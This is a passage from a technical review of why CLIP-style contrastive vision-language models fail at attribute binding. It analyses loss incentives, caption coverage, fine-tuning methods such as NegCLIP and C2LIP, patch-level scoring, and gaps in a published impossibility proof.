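The COCO test has 5,000 pictures, so even 20% is about a thousand times better than guessing. Most of CLIP's success at retrieval doesn't depend on word order. However, CLIP lost about a third of its correct captions on COCO when all the words were shuffled, compared with 15% for BLIP. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' description of the losses as marginal for most models therefore doesn't apply to CLIP.

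These results also don't directly test what training rewards. The models had learned from ordinary captions and pictures, so scores may have dropped partly because the shuffled ones were unfamiliar. A model trained on shuffled captions might do better. On the other hand, even if a model retrieves well without word order, word order might still improve its score.

Two training experiments give more direct evidence. Tejankar and colleagues (2021), cited by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, replaced the training captions with bags of words and found no significant harm to zero-shot classification. That task hardly needs binding, though, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to name objects without word order.

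Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the ordinary contrastive loss, as a control for their version with hard negatives. This made CLIP much better at retrieval on COCO, where it ranked the right caption first 59% of the time instead of 50%, and the right picture 42% instead of 30%. But it also made CLIP less sensitive to word order. CLIP picked the original caption over scrambled ones 36% of the time on COCO, down from 46%, and 50% on Flickr30k, down from 59%. Accuracy on ARO's swapped attributes rose only from 62% to 65%. However, the batches contained only 1,024 pairs, so captions with the same words shared a batch less often than they would in CLIP's original training.

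### How much loss is at stake

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the incentive. Suppose a model gives a picture's true caption the probability $p$ among the captions in the batch. Now replace an unrelated caption, whose probability was close to zero, with a swapped version of the true one. If the model can't tell the two apart, they get equal scores, and the probability of the true caption falls to $p/(1+p)$. The loss for this picture rises by

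$$
-\log\frac{p}{1+p}+\log p=\log(1+p),
$$

which is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the model is otherwise certain of the right answer.

Let $q$ be the probability that a random caption is a swapped version of the true one. A batch of $N$ pairs then contains about $Nq$ such captions for each picture. If this number is small, the average cost of ignoring binding is about

$$
\Delta L\approx Nq\log 2 .
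$$

CLIP was trained on batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs of pictures and captions. If $q$ is one in a million, $Nq$ is 0.033, and failing to bind concepts adds about 0.023 nats to the loss per picture (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log N$, or 10.4 nats. Learning to recognise concepts could remove nearly all of this, leaving only the last 0.2% to be removed by learning to bind them.

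The loss for matching captions to pictures rises by the same amount, because the swapped caption's own picture is also in the batch. Averaging the losses for the two directions therefore leaves the estimate unchanged.

The value of $q$ is only an illustration, and the result is proportional to it. If $q$ were one in a hundred million, the extra loss would be 0.0002 nats. The calculation also assumes that captions enter the batch independently and that the model is otherwise perfect. A less certain model would gain less, because $\log(1+p)$ is smaller when $p$ is smaller.

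Counting only complete swaps makes the estimate too low. If a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and another picture's caption is "a blue cube", only a model with binding can lower that caption's score because the cube is the wrong color. A model without binding can still give a higher score to the true caption, which mentions more of what is in the picture.

A small average can still come from many examples. If $q$ is one in a million, about 1,070 pictures in each batch of 32,768 would meet a swapped version of their caption. Each would add at most 0.69 nats, and the others would add nothing. So the loss contains a signal for binding, but improving concept recognition would reduce the loss much more until the model recognizes concepts very well.

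Koishigarina and colleagues could repair binding on CLEVR without adding swapped captions. If all combinations of objects are equally common in CLEVR, $q$ is about 1/192, and about three-quarters of the pictures in a batch of 256 would be compared with a swapped version of their caption.

### The best possible solution includes binding

The opposing argument starts from the scores that would make the loss as low as possible. Suppose a picture $x$ comes with $N$ captions, one written for it and the others drawn at random from all captions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $t_j$ is the one written for the picture is

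$$
\frac{p(t_j\mid x)/p(t_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid x)/p(t_k)} .
$$

CLIP's loss contains a fraction of the same form, with $e^{\,u\cdot v/\tau}$ in place of each ratio. The model gives exactly the right probabilities if

$$
\frac{u\cdot v}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+\text{constant}.
$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the picture and the caption. Word2vec's dot products approximate the same quantity for pairs of words. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) restates an earlier proof that such scores minimise the symmetric loss in the limit of large batches. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to SigLIP's sigmoid loss.

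These ideal scores depend on binding. Suppose that "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", each make up one in a million captions. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, suppose the correct caption has a probability of one in ten, and the swapped one, which someone might write by mistake, one in a hundred million. Dividing each probability by the caption's overall frequency gives ratios of 100,000 and 0.01, whose natural logarithms differ by 16.1. At a temperature of 0.01, the two cosine similarities should therefore differ by 0.16.

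This difference would be the same if both captions were a thousand times rarer but still as likely to describe the picture. When a caption and its swapped version rarely appear in the same batch, a model loses little by ignoring binding, but the ideal scores don't change. The incentive to encode binding is therefore weak, but not zero.

A model can come very close to the lowest loss without binding, however. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard inequality

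$$
I\ge\log N-L,
$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the image and text embeddings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The right-hand side can never exceed $\log N$. In the example with $q$ at one in a million, a model that is perfect except for binding already reaches 99.8% of this maximum.

Uesaka and colleagues say real training may miss the optimum because it can settle on a worse solution, or because dot products of vectors with few coordinates may be unable to represent the ideal scores. Trager and colleagues make a similar point about the number of coordinates. The ideal scores form a table with one row for each picture and one column for each caption. Dot products of vectors with $d$ coordinates can only produce tables of rank $d$ or less, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of at most $d$ basic rows. CLIP's embeddings have several hundred coordinates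 and it learned from 400 million pairs, so it generally has to approximate the table.

An approximation trained to lower the loss will tend to be most accurate where errors would raise the loss most. CLIP's embeddings have room for all the adjectives and objects in a collection such as MIT-States, but not for arbitrary interactions among them. An encoder would probably represent the individual adjectives and objects first, because they help match nearly every picture to its caption. Limited space can't be the whole explanation, though, since CLIP also fails on scenes with only a few colours and shapes.

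### What captions leave out

Contrastive training can reward binding only if captions mention the attributes. An image shows far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder processes it without access to the caption. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue that the encoder therefore emphasizes what captions usually mention, which is mostly objects. It represents attributes on a smaller scale or with fewer dimensions, so that the similarity between image and caption falls less when the caption leaves them out.

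The invented vectors from earlier show this for binding. The picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the embedding (2, 0, 0, 0, 0.6), with the pairing in the last coordinate. If the embedding of a caption without colours is the average over all colours, "a cube and a sphere" has the embedding (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.96, but it would be 1 if the picture's embedding left out the pairing. This drop does little harm, because the extra coordinate also lowers the picture's similarity to competing captions.

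Schrodi and colleagues tested whether models favour objects over attributes. They measured how much more similar two pictures are when they show the same object than when they show different ones, then subtracted the corresponding figure for attributes. The difference was positive for most of the 98 contrastive models tested, so objects influenced the similarities more than attributes did in those models.

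Attribute words were more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, so the number of object words doesn't explain CLIP's bias toward objects. Schrodi and colleagues propose that the bias depends on how often captions mention something *when it is in the picture*. "Red" may be a very common word overall, even if most captions of red cars just say "car".

They tested this by training five models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other ways. Each model's captions always mentioned one chosen factor, plus another picked at random. Each model became biased towards the factor that was always mentioned, whether or not it was the digit. In another experiment, every caption named the digit, and they varied how many other attributes it named. Naming more attributes reduced the bias towards digits and improved accuracy.

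These experiments show that captions determine which concepts a model emphasises. They don't test binding, because each picture contains a single digit. Among the 98 models, those with a smaller bias towards objects weren't reliably more accurate on attributes, so reducing the bias may not be enough to improve attribute recognition, let alone binding.

### Training with and without a need for binding

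Gurung and colleagues extended this digit collection to test binding. They placed one or two digits in a grid of nine cells and varied each digit's colour, size, rotation, thickness, swelling and fractures. A typical caption is "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". They trained small CLIP models from scratch on different versions of the data. All the experiments used the ordinary contrastive loss except those with hard negatives. Unlike the retrieval tests, these experiments show directly whether changing the data makes the loss reward binding.

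They varied four properties of the data: how often a picture contains two digits, how often the caption mentions both, how many attributes it gives for each digit, and how often one digit is salient. A salient digit is always in the centre of the picture, and the caption always mentions it first. To find realistic values, they examined 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M, a dataset collected from the web. They estimated that 95% of the pictures contained several objects, that captions mentioned about 60% of the objects, and that about 90% of the pictures had a salient object. Most objects had no attribute in the caption, so the realistic setting uses an average of 0.57 attributes per object.

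In the "ideal" setting, every picture has two digits, every caption mentions both, and neither is salient. Captions give an average of 3.5 of each digit's six attributes. The binding test swaps one attribute between the two digits in a caption, so guessing scores 50%. It includes only pictures where the model recognises that attribute on both digits, which keeps recognition errors from counting as binding errors.

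| Training data | Batch size | Embedding length | Colour | Rotation | Fractures | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Realistic | 256 | 32 | 51% | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Realistic | 16 | 256 | 51% | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 55% | 74% | 50% | 59% |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 95% | 92% | 62% | 83% |
| Ideal | 16 | 256 | 88% | 98% | 60% | 85% |
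| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The last row shows that a dual encoder can learn binding with the ordinary contrastive loss and no specially made wrong captions. But it barely learns binding with the same loss when captions are incomplete (first row).

Gurung and colleagues conclude that larger batches and models don't enable binding on realistic data. That is slightly too strong, since using both together raised accuracy to 74% for rotation and 65% for size. With the longer embeddings, larger batches added 14 points to the average on ideal data but only 6 on realistic data. This fits the estimate $Nq\log 2$, which implies that a larger batch matters little if captions that require binding are very rare. But the largest batch in the table has only 256 pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment what a batch of 32,768 would do.

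To see which property matters most, they started from the ideal data and made one property realistic at a time, using the small batch and short embeddings:

| Training data | Colour | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 83% |
| Only 0.57 attributes per object | 51% | 55% |
| One object salient in 90% of pictures | 56% | 57% |
| Two objects in 95% of pictures | 84% | 82% |
| Both objects mentioned in 60% of captions | 96% | 84% |
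| All four realistic | 50% | 52% |

Gurung and colleagues emphasise saliency, but having few attributes in the captions harmed binding slightly more. They suggest that a salient object gives the model a shortcut, because the model can match many image-caption pairs by representing mainly that object's attributes. The other two properties had little effect at their realistic values, though lowering them further reduced binding accuracy in separate experiments.

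Accuracy rose as captions gave more attributes, up to about 3.5 per object, and then fell. Gurung and colleagues think that a long list of attributes is often unique in its batch, so the model can find the right caption without knowing which digit has which attribute. A similar effect may explain why the models often bound colour poorly although they recognised it easily. Colour has seven values, more than any other attribute, so knowing which colours are present already rules out many captions.

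Gurung and colleagues kept some pairs of attributes and digits, such as green with 0, out of the training data. The four properties affected binding in much the same way on these new pairs, so the models had not just memorised particular pairs.

Adding swapped captions to every batch of the realistic data as hard negatives guarantees that binding affects the loss. This raised average accuracy from 52% to 67%, and adding similar pictures as well raised it to 69%. Both figures are well below the 83% that the same small model reached on ideal data without hard negatives. One likely reason is that the realistic captions mention so few attributes that there is little to swap.

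It is uncertain how well these results apply to photographs, which contain far more kinds of objects and attributes than the digit pictures. The realistic values also come from only 100 examples, and Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as an object was partly a matter of judgement. Yang, Wu and colleagues improved CLIP's performance on swapped attributes by training it on long captions of real pictures, which is consistent with these results. But the longer captions differed in many ways, so this comparison can't show whether the extra attributes caused the gain.

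## What happens when training or scoring is changed to reward binding?

CLIP gets better at rejecting swapped captions when its training rewards binding, but it still does much worse than people. Fine-tuning with swapped captions raises its accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps from 64% to 75%, but usually makes it somewhat worse at classification. Some models trained with altered captions also reject correct captions that use different words. Comparing individual words with individual image patches helps the original CLIP only a little.

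Changing CLIP's training or scoring also tests why it fails at binding. If it fails because its training batches rarely contain swapped captions, adding them should help. If the cause is that each encoder outputs a single vector, scoring with the vectors of separate words and patches should help, even without further training.

### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO with harder batches. For each caption, a program adds a copy with two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases swapped. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water." For each picture, they also add one of the three most similar pictures by CLIP similarity, along with that similar picture's true and swapped captions.

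If $v_j^-$ is the embedding of the swapped version of caption $j$, the new loss is

$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}+e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j^-/\tau}\right)}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].
$$

The model now has to pick each picture's caption from $2N$ candidates instead of $N$. The right-hand fraction stays the same, because a swapped caption has no matching picture. Ignoring binding can now raise the loss from the left-hand term by up to $\log 2$ for every picture, or about 0.35 nats after averaging over the two directions. That is about 15 times the increase in the earlier example with one swapped caption in a million.

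NegCLIP scored 81% on ARO's relations, compared with 59% for CLIP and 63% for a CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with ordinary batches. The results for individual relations suggest that much of this gain did not depend on the picture:

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
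| on | 1,684 | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| wearing | 949 | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| in front of | 588 | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 34% | 29% |

Left and right are the clearest test because the swapped caption is usually just as plausible, and NegCLIP did no better than guessing on them. It did almost perfectly on "wearing", where the swapped caption is absurd whatever the picture shows. It scored 29% on "behind", far worse than guessing. This may be because captions tend to mention the foreground object first and the model learned to score that order higher, which would help with "in front of" and hurt with "behind".

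SugarCrepe's balanced items give better evidence of binding. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found that NegCLIP scored 75% on both swapped attributes and swapped objects, compared with 64% and 61% for CLIP. Across all item types, NegCLIP averaged 82.5% and CLIP 73.1%. However, NegCLIP was trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's captions. Kang and colleagues found no improvement on the coloured shapes of CLEVR-bind, where NegCLIP scored 21.8%, about the same as CLIP and slightly below chance.

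### Correct captions in different words

Training with swapped captions shows a model many small changes that make a caption false and none that leave it true, so the model could learn to treat any change as an error. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* with "hard positives", altered captions that still fit the picture. They took pictures with a correct and a wrong caption from ARO and another benchmark, VL-Checklist, and added a hard positive to each. Some hard positives change the order, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open door and the crouched cat". Others replace a word or phrase, such as "next to" with "near".

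A model passes if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one, which people managed 99% of the time. Requiring both to score higher, instead of just one, lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.9% according to the paper's abstract, or 14.9% according to its introduction. For seven methods of fine-tuning with hard negatives, the drop was as large as 38.7%. Some drop is expected because the accuracy of random guessing would fall from 50% to 33%. CLIP's drop is smaller than those 17 points, but the largest drop among the fine-tuning methods is bigger.

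One picture of brown grass illustrates the problem. The table gives three models' similarity scores for it:

| Caption | CLIP | Fine-tuned with hard negatives | Fine-tuned with hard negatives and positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on hard negatives made the second model score "brown" above "blue", but the model gave "chestnut" the lowest score. To train the third model, Kamath and colleagues added nearly 600,000 hard positives to the fine-tuning data. This reduced the problem, but training on reordered captions or on synonyms helped only with the same kind of edit. The models seem to have learned about particular kinds of edit rather than a general rule for when two captions mean the same thing.

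The problem is much worse for some models than for others. Pham and colleagues tested several on SugarCrepe++, which also requires two correct captions to beat a wrong one. In the table, NegCLIP, CE-CLIP, DAC-LLM and CLIC all trained with altered captions, and the first two columns of results are for swapped attributes:

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
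| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1% | 45.2% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.4% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 77.0% | 32.3% | 40.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.2% | 32.9% | 51.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.0% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| CLIC | 74.0% | 62.2% | 66.6% |

NegCLIP kept its lead of about ten points over CLIP on the stricter test, SugarCrepe++. CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM did no better than chance on it, despite similar scores on the original SugarCrepe. In Pham and colleagues' comparison with CLIP ViT-B/16, CLIC gained almost 14 points on SugarCrepe++ and lost less than two on ImageNet. Training with hard negatives therefore doesn't always make a model give new wording lower scores or greatly reduce its classification accuracy. NegCLIP lost nearly eight points on ImageNet in these tests, but three in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests.

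### Training on noun phrases

Pham and colleagues improved binding without using any wrong captions. They argue that a short phrase such as "a red couch" rewards binding more than a long caption does, because many pictures contain a couch that isn't red and something else that is. If the batch includes such a picture, the model has to represent which thing is red to avoid matching the picture with the phrase.

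Their method, C2LIP, fine-tunes SigLIP on CC3M, using captions that describe objects and attributes in more detail than the originals. A parser finds the noun phrases in each caption, and the method pools the text encoder's word vectors for each phrase into one vector, $c$. An extra loss then raises the similarity between $c$ and the embedding of its own picture, and lowers its similarity to other pictures. A further loss compares $c$ with a vector built from the patches that best match the phrase:

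$$
\hat v(c)=\sum_p a_p(c)\,w_p .
$$

Here $w_p$ is the vector of patch $p$, and the weights $a_p(c)$ are larger for patches more similar to $c$. This loss trains the patch vectors directly, before the encoder pools them into one embedding. After training, C2LIP compares a single image embedding with a single text embedding, as SigLIP does.

The table shows SugarCrepe accuracy as the losses are added one at a time:

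| Training | Attributes swapped | Objects swapped | Relation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 71.5% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned with the ordinary loss | 74.2% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Plus the noun-phrase loss | 78.5% | 66.5% | 78.5% |
| Plus the patch loss (C2LIP) | 78.8% | 67.3% | 78.9% |

The noun-phrase loss accounts for most of C2LIP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The loss that acts before pooling added less than one point on each measure, even though Pham and colleagues consider pooling a root cause of the binding problem. Giving this second loss 50 times as much weight slightly lowered the average across all item types. On the 246 swapped-object items, the two losses together gained only two points, or about five items.

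C2LIP also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the attribute swaps of SugarCrepe++ (66.2% vs. 57.2%), so its gains don't come from giving reworded captions lower scores. Retrieval on COCO and Flickr30k improved too. But zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy at identifying aircraft types from 43.8% to 32.8%.

Pham and colleagues' more plausible explanation for the drop on ImageNet is that ImageNet mostly requires a model to recognise the most prominent object, while C2LIP's losses train the embedding to represent every object in the caption. They also attribute the drop partly to the narrower range of pictures in CC3M, but this can't explain much of it, because SigLIP still scored 75.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

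Results for SigLIP 2 suggest that a model can get better at binding without getting worse at classification. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size averaged 71.9% on SugarCrepe's object and attribute swaps, compared with 65.8% for SigLIP and 73.1% for C2LIP. It scored 57.9% on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, slightly above C2LIP's 55.2%, and 78.5% on ImageNet. Its training combines several objectives, so this comparison does not show which of them helped.

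### Comparing words with patches

Other repairs keep CLIP's encoders frozen and use the individual vectors for each word or word piece and each image patch, which CLIP's usual score ignores. Kang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of every word vector with every patch vector, then feed the resulting table, a "dense cosine similarity map", to a small convolutional network that produces the final score. Words such as "left of" have no clear counterpart among the patches, so they replace each such word's row in the table with a random pattern fixed for that word.

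The network trained on about 20,000 examples, including wrong captions and pictures as hard negatives. Trained on COCO, it raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp's spatial arrangements. It receives only the similarities, not the words or the picture, so it can apply a learned pattern to concepts absent from its training. The network helped less on natural sentences. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, a version trained on synthetic scenes scored 59.8%, about the same as CLIP (60.2%). A version that used a language model to simplify captions and find new relation words reached 63.8%.

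Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABE-CLIP*, change the score without training anything. For each word, their method averages the similarities to the five best-matching patches, and then averages over the words. That isn't enough for binding, because in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" the word "red" may match patches of the cylinder. The method therefore uses a parser to find which attribute belongs to which object, and changes the vector for "cube" to

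$$
t'_{\text{cube}}=t_{\text{cube}}+b_{\text{red}}-b_{\text{yellow}} .
$$

The vector $b_{\text{red}}$ is the average change in the word vectors of similar objects when "red" comes before them. It is much like an ideal word and relies on the same assumption, that an attribute shifts the vectors of different objects in roughly the same way. The method adds the object's vector to the attribute's and combines the result with CLIP's ordinary score. Since the parser supplies the pairing of words, success would not show that CLIP's text encoder had represented that pairing.

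BindCLIP, by Song and colleagues, trains a scorer with about 520,000 parameters on COCO pictures with correct and altered captions. The scorer takes two candidate captions at once and distributes a limited amount of weight between their words and the image patches. Assigning a patch to "red" leaves less for "blue", so the patch can't fully support both words.

The table compares the three methods on swapped attributes, with the accuracy of the encoder's ordinary score before each arrow:

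| Method | Encoder | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe attribute swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense similarity maps | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.8% → 68.1% | |
| ABE-CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.9% → 67.1% | 64.9% → 64.9% |
| ABE-CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.6% → 62.8% | 62.5% → 63.4% |
| ABE-CLIP | FG-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 64.7% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 82.0% |
| BindCLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 61.6% → 63.5% | 62.3% → 65.5% |

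ABE-CLIP's large gains occur only with FG-CLIP, whose training matched regions of pictures with phrases and used hard negatives. With the original CLIP, Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "strawberry" often failed to match the right patches. They tuned the balance between the old and new scores on the test collections, which favours their method but is unlikely to explain gains of 11 to 20 points. Retrieval hardly changed. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the right COCO picture came first for 33.3% of captions, up from 33.0%.

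BindCLIP's gain of 3.15 points on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 6.61. Its gain on ARO's relations, from 53.8% to 57.2%, is more certain, with an interval of 2.86 to 4.06 points. On What'sUp, BindCLIP got both pictures right in 17 of 410 pairs, while CLIP did so in four.

Song and colleagues also tested whether these gains came from matching words to patches. They kept the total weight of each word and each patch but removed the information about which words went with which patches. Accuracy fell by 0.97 points on ARO's relations and rose by 0.88 on its attributes. The matching therefore helps with spatial arrangement but doesn't explain the improvement on attributes.

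One argument that BindCLIP's preferences must come from the picture is that exchanging the two captions reverses the sign of the score. This rules out a bias towards whichever caption comes first, but not a bias towards the more plausible caption, which would also reverse the sign.

Caption length can produce misleading gains too. Song and colleagues also tried adding to CLIP's score an untrained score based on how well each word matches its most similar image patches. The best version raised SugarCrepe accuracy by 1.81 points, but the gain disappeared when they kept only caption pairs of equal length.

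All three methods require more computing resources for large searches. With BindCLIP, a search engine would need 576 patch vectors from each of two layers for every picture, instead of one embedding. BindCLIP also scores captions in pairs, so it can't simply rank pictures by their similarity to a stored query vector.

### Incentives, pooling and new combinations

NegCLIP and C2LIP still compare one vector with another, so their gains show that this design can represent binding better than the original CLIP did. The gains also support the view that ordinary batches do too little to train the encoders to represent binding. C2LIP provides stronger evidence because its training uses no altered captions, which a model could learn to reject by their style, and because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data improved binding less.

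It is less clear whether these models learned to bind in general. No experiment excluded particular attribute-object pairs from all of a model's training, including pre-training. NegCLIP did not improve on coloured shapes, and LABCLIP failed on colour-shape pairs that its matrix was not trained on. The dense similarity maps improved on unfamiliar concepts but still got most of CLEVR-bind wrong. C2LIP was trained on CC3M and improved on tests made from COCO, so its gains extend to new pictures and captions, though not necessarily to new combinations.

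ABE-CLIP changes only the score, so it helps separate the effect of training from that of pooling. The dense maps and BindCLIP also change the training data, since their scorers learned from hard negatives. ABE-CLIP helped the original CLIP much less than it helped FG-CLIP, whereas the gains should have been about the same if pooling were the only obstacle. This suggests that CLIP's word and patch vectors don't match well enough to recover the pairing this way. CLIP's loss compares only the pooled embeddings, so it doesn't directly train those vectors to match. FG-CLIP's training does, yet its ordinary score still reached only 65% on ARO's attributes, so in that model much of the useful information is lost or goes unused when the score relies on one vector per picture.

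## Can a single vector per image represent binding at all?

A single vector can represent binding, at least when a scene contains only a few objects. Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders with 512-dimensional embeddings that almost always identified the right objects, even ones that had never appeared in training. Kang and colleagues argue that no space like CLIP's can represent both the content of a picture and the pairing of its attributes with its objects, but their proof leaves out the systematic interaction terms that would distinguish the pairings. The number of dimensions does set a limit, but it matters much more for crowded scenes than for pairs of objects.

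### The impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues imagine an encoder that can assign any unit vector to any picture or caption. They ask whether some arrangement of these vectors would let cosine similarity handle the content of pictures, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They claim in the abstract that no arrangement can handle any two of these at once, but their proofs only cover pairs that include the content of pictures.

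Let $u(x)$ be the embedding of a picture of object $x$, $u(x_a)$ the embedding of the same object with attribute $a$, and $v$ the embedding of a text. For content and binding, they require the following:

| | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | $u(x,y)\cdot v(x)>u(x,y)\cdot v(z)$ | A picture matches the objects in it better than other objects |
| Content | $u(x_a)\cdot u(x_b)>u(x_a)\cdot u(y)$ | Changing the attribute matters less than changing the object |
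| Binding | $u(x_a)\cdot u(x_b)<1$ | Changing the attribute changes the embedding |
| Binding | $u(x_a)\cdot v(a)>u(x_b)\cdot v(a)$ | A red car matches "red" better than a black car does |
| Binding | $u(x_a,y_b)\cdot u(x_b,y_a)<1$ | Swapped scenes have different embeddings |

The last requirement is very weak. It is met whenever the two scenes have different embeddings, even if the right caption doesn't score higher than the swapped one. If even this requirement conflicted with representing content, no training method could help.

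The first lemma states that the embedding of two objects must be the sum of their separate embeddings, scaled to length one. To derive it, Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector $u(x_1,x_2)$ that maximises

$$
u(x_1,x_2)\cdot\Big(u(x_1)+u(x_2)-\sum_{j\ge 3}u(x_j)\Big)
=u(x_1,x_2)\cdot\Big(2u(x_1)+2u(x_2)-\sum_{j}u(x_j)\Big).
$$

They take the last sum, over all objects, to be approximately zero. The best vector then points in the same direction as $u(x_1)+u(x_2)$.

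The second lemma concerns attributes. Since changing the attribute matters less than changing the object, they write $u(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,u(x)+p\,v(a)$, where $\delta$ is small and $p$ keeps the length at one. If two objects are equally close to each attribute, as a car and a ball might be to "red" and "black", then $p$ is the same for both objects, and so is the corresponding number $q$ for the second attribute. Adding the two objects gives

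$$
u(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(u(x)+u(y)\big)+p\,v(a)+q\,v(b)\;\propto\;u(x_b,y_a).
$$

The swapped scenes therefore have the same embedding, which violates the last requirement.

### Gaps in the proof

The first lemma doesn't follow from the requirements, because they are inequalities. If the scaled sum satisfies them, so does every vector close enough to it. Maximising picks out one vector from this region, but an encoder can satisfy the requirements without using that one. The maximisation also compares the scene with pictures of single objects, whereas the requirements compare it with texts.

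The assumption that all the object vectors add up to zero is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues justify it by saying that random vectors in high dimensions spread out roughly symmetrically, but this makes their average small, not their sum. The sum of 1,000 random unit vectors has a length of about 32, while $2u(x_1)+2u(x_2)$ has a length of about 2.8. If the 1,000 vectors were exactly at right angles to each other, the best vector would have a cosine of 0.03 with each of the two objects present and −0.03 with each of the 998 absent ones, so it would mostly encode which objects are absent.

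The paper's supplement derives a regular simplex, an arrangement of equally spaced vectors that add up to zero, by requiring every pair of objects to have the same cosine similarity. But vectors at right angles to each other also meet this condition, and they don't add up to zero.

Even if the first lemma were true, it would do little harm, because adding object vectors preserves the pairing unless each object vector is itself a sum of concept vectors. The second lemma makes exactly that assumption. The requirements imply that "red" moves an object's embedding towards $v(\text{red})$, but they don't rule out a further change that depends on the object. Suppose the embedding of $x_a$ contains an extra term $w(x,a)$. The sums for the two scenes then differ by

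$$
w(x,a)+w(y,b)-w(x,b)-w(y,a),
$$

which is zero only for special choices of $w$.

Kang and colleagues anticipate this objection and simulate the extra term with random noise. They report that the cosine similarity between the swapped scenes stays at about 1, whatever weight they give the noise. But a cosine slightly below 1 satisfies their requirement. Random noise is also the wrong test for a claim that no suitable space exists, since an ideal encoder could have extra terms suited to the task.

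A small invented space meets all five requirements. It has one coordinate for each of three shapes, one for colour and one for the pairing:

| Object | Embedding before scaling |
|---|---|
| red cube | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0.3) |
| blue cube | (2, 0, 0, −1, −0.3) |
| red sphere | (0, 2, 0, 1, −0.3) |
| blue sphere | (0, 2, 0, −1, 0.3) |
| red cylinder | (0, 0, 2, 1, 0) |
| blue cylinder | (0, 0, 2, −1, 0) |

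The word "cube" and a picture of a cube with no particular colour both have the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the other shapes follow the same pattern. "Red" is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and "blue" is (0, 0, 0, −1, 0). A scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, as the first lemma requires. A red cube and a blue sphere give (2, 2, 0, 0, 0.6), while a blue cube and a red sphere give (2, 2, 0, 0, −0.6). The cosine similarity between the two scenes is 0.91.

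If captions have the same embeddings as the scenes they describe, a picture scores 1 with its own caption and 0.91 with the swapped one. The picture scores 0.64 with "red cube" and "blue sphere" but 0.59 with "blue cube" and "red sphere". Cosine similarity between single vectors is therefore compatible with binding, although the example doesn't show that training would produce such a space.

The proof about spatial relations also replaces inequalities with a maximisation. It uses three images of the same two objects, the first of which shares the objects' location with the second and their left-right relation with the third. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the parts of the embeddings that represent the arrangement. Kang and colleagues require $e_1\cdot e_2>0$ and $e_1\cdot e_3>0$, but their maximisation yields $e_3=-e_2$, so the two inequalities can't both hold. They do both hold if $e_2$ and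 $e_3$ are at right angles and $e_1$ lies halfway between them.

### What the proof predicts about retraining

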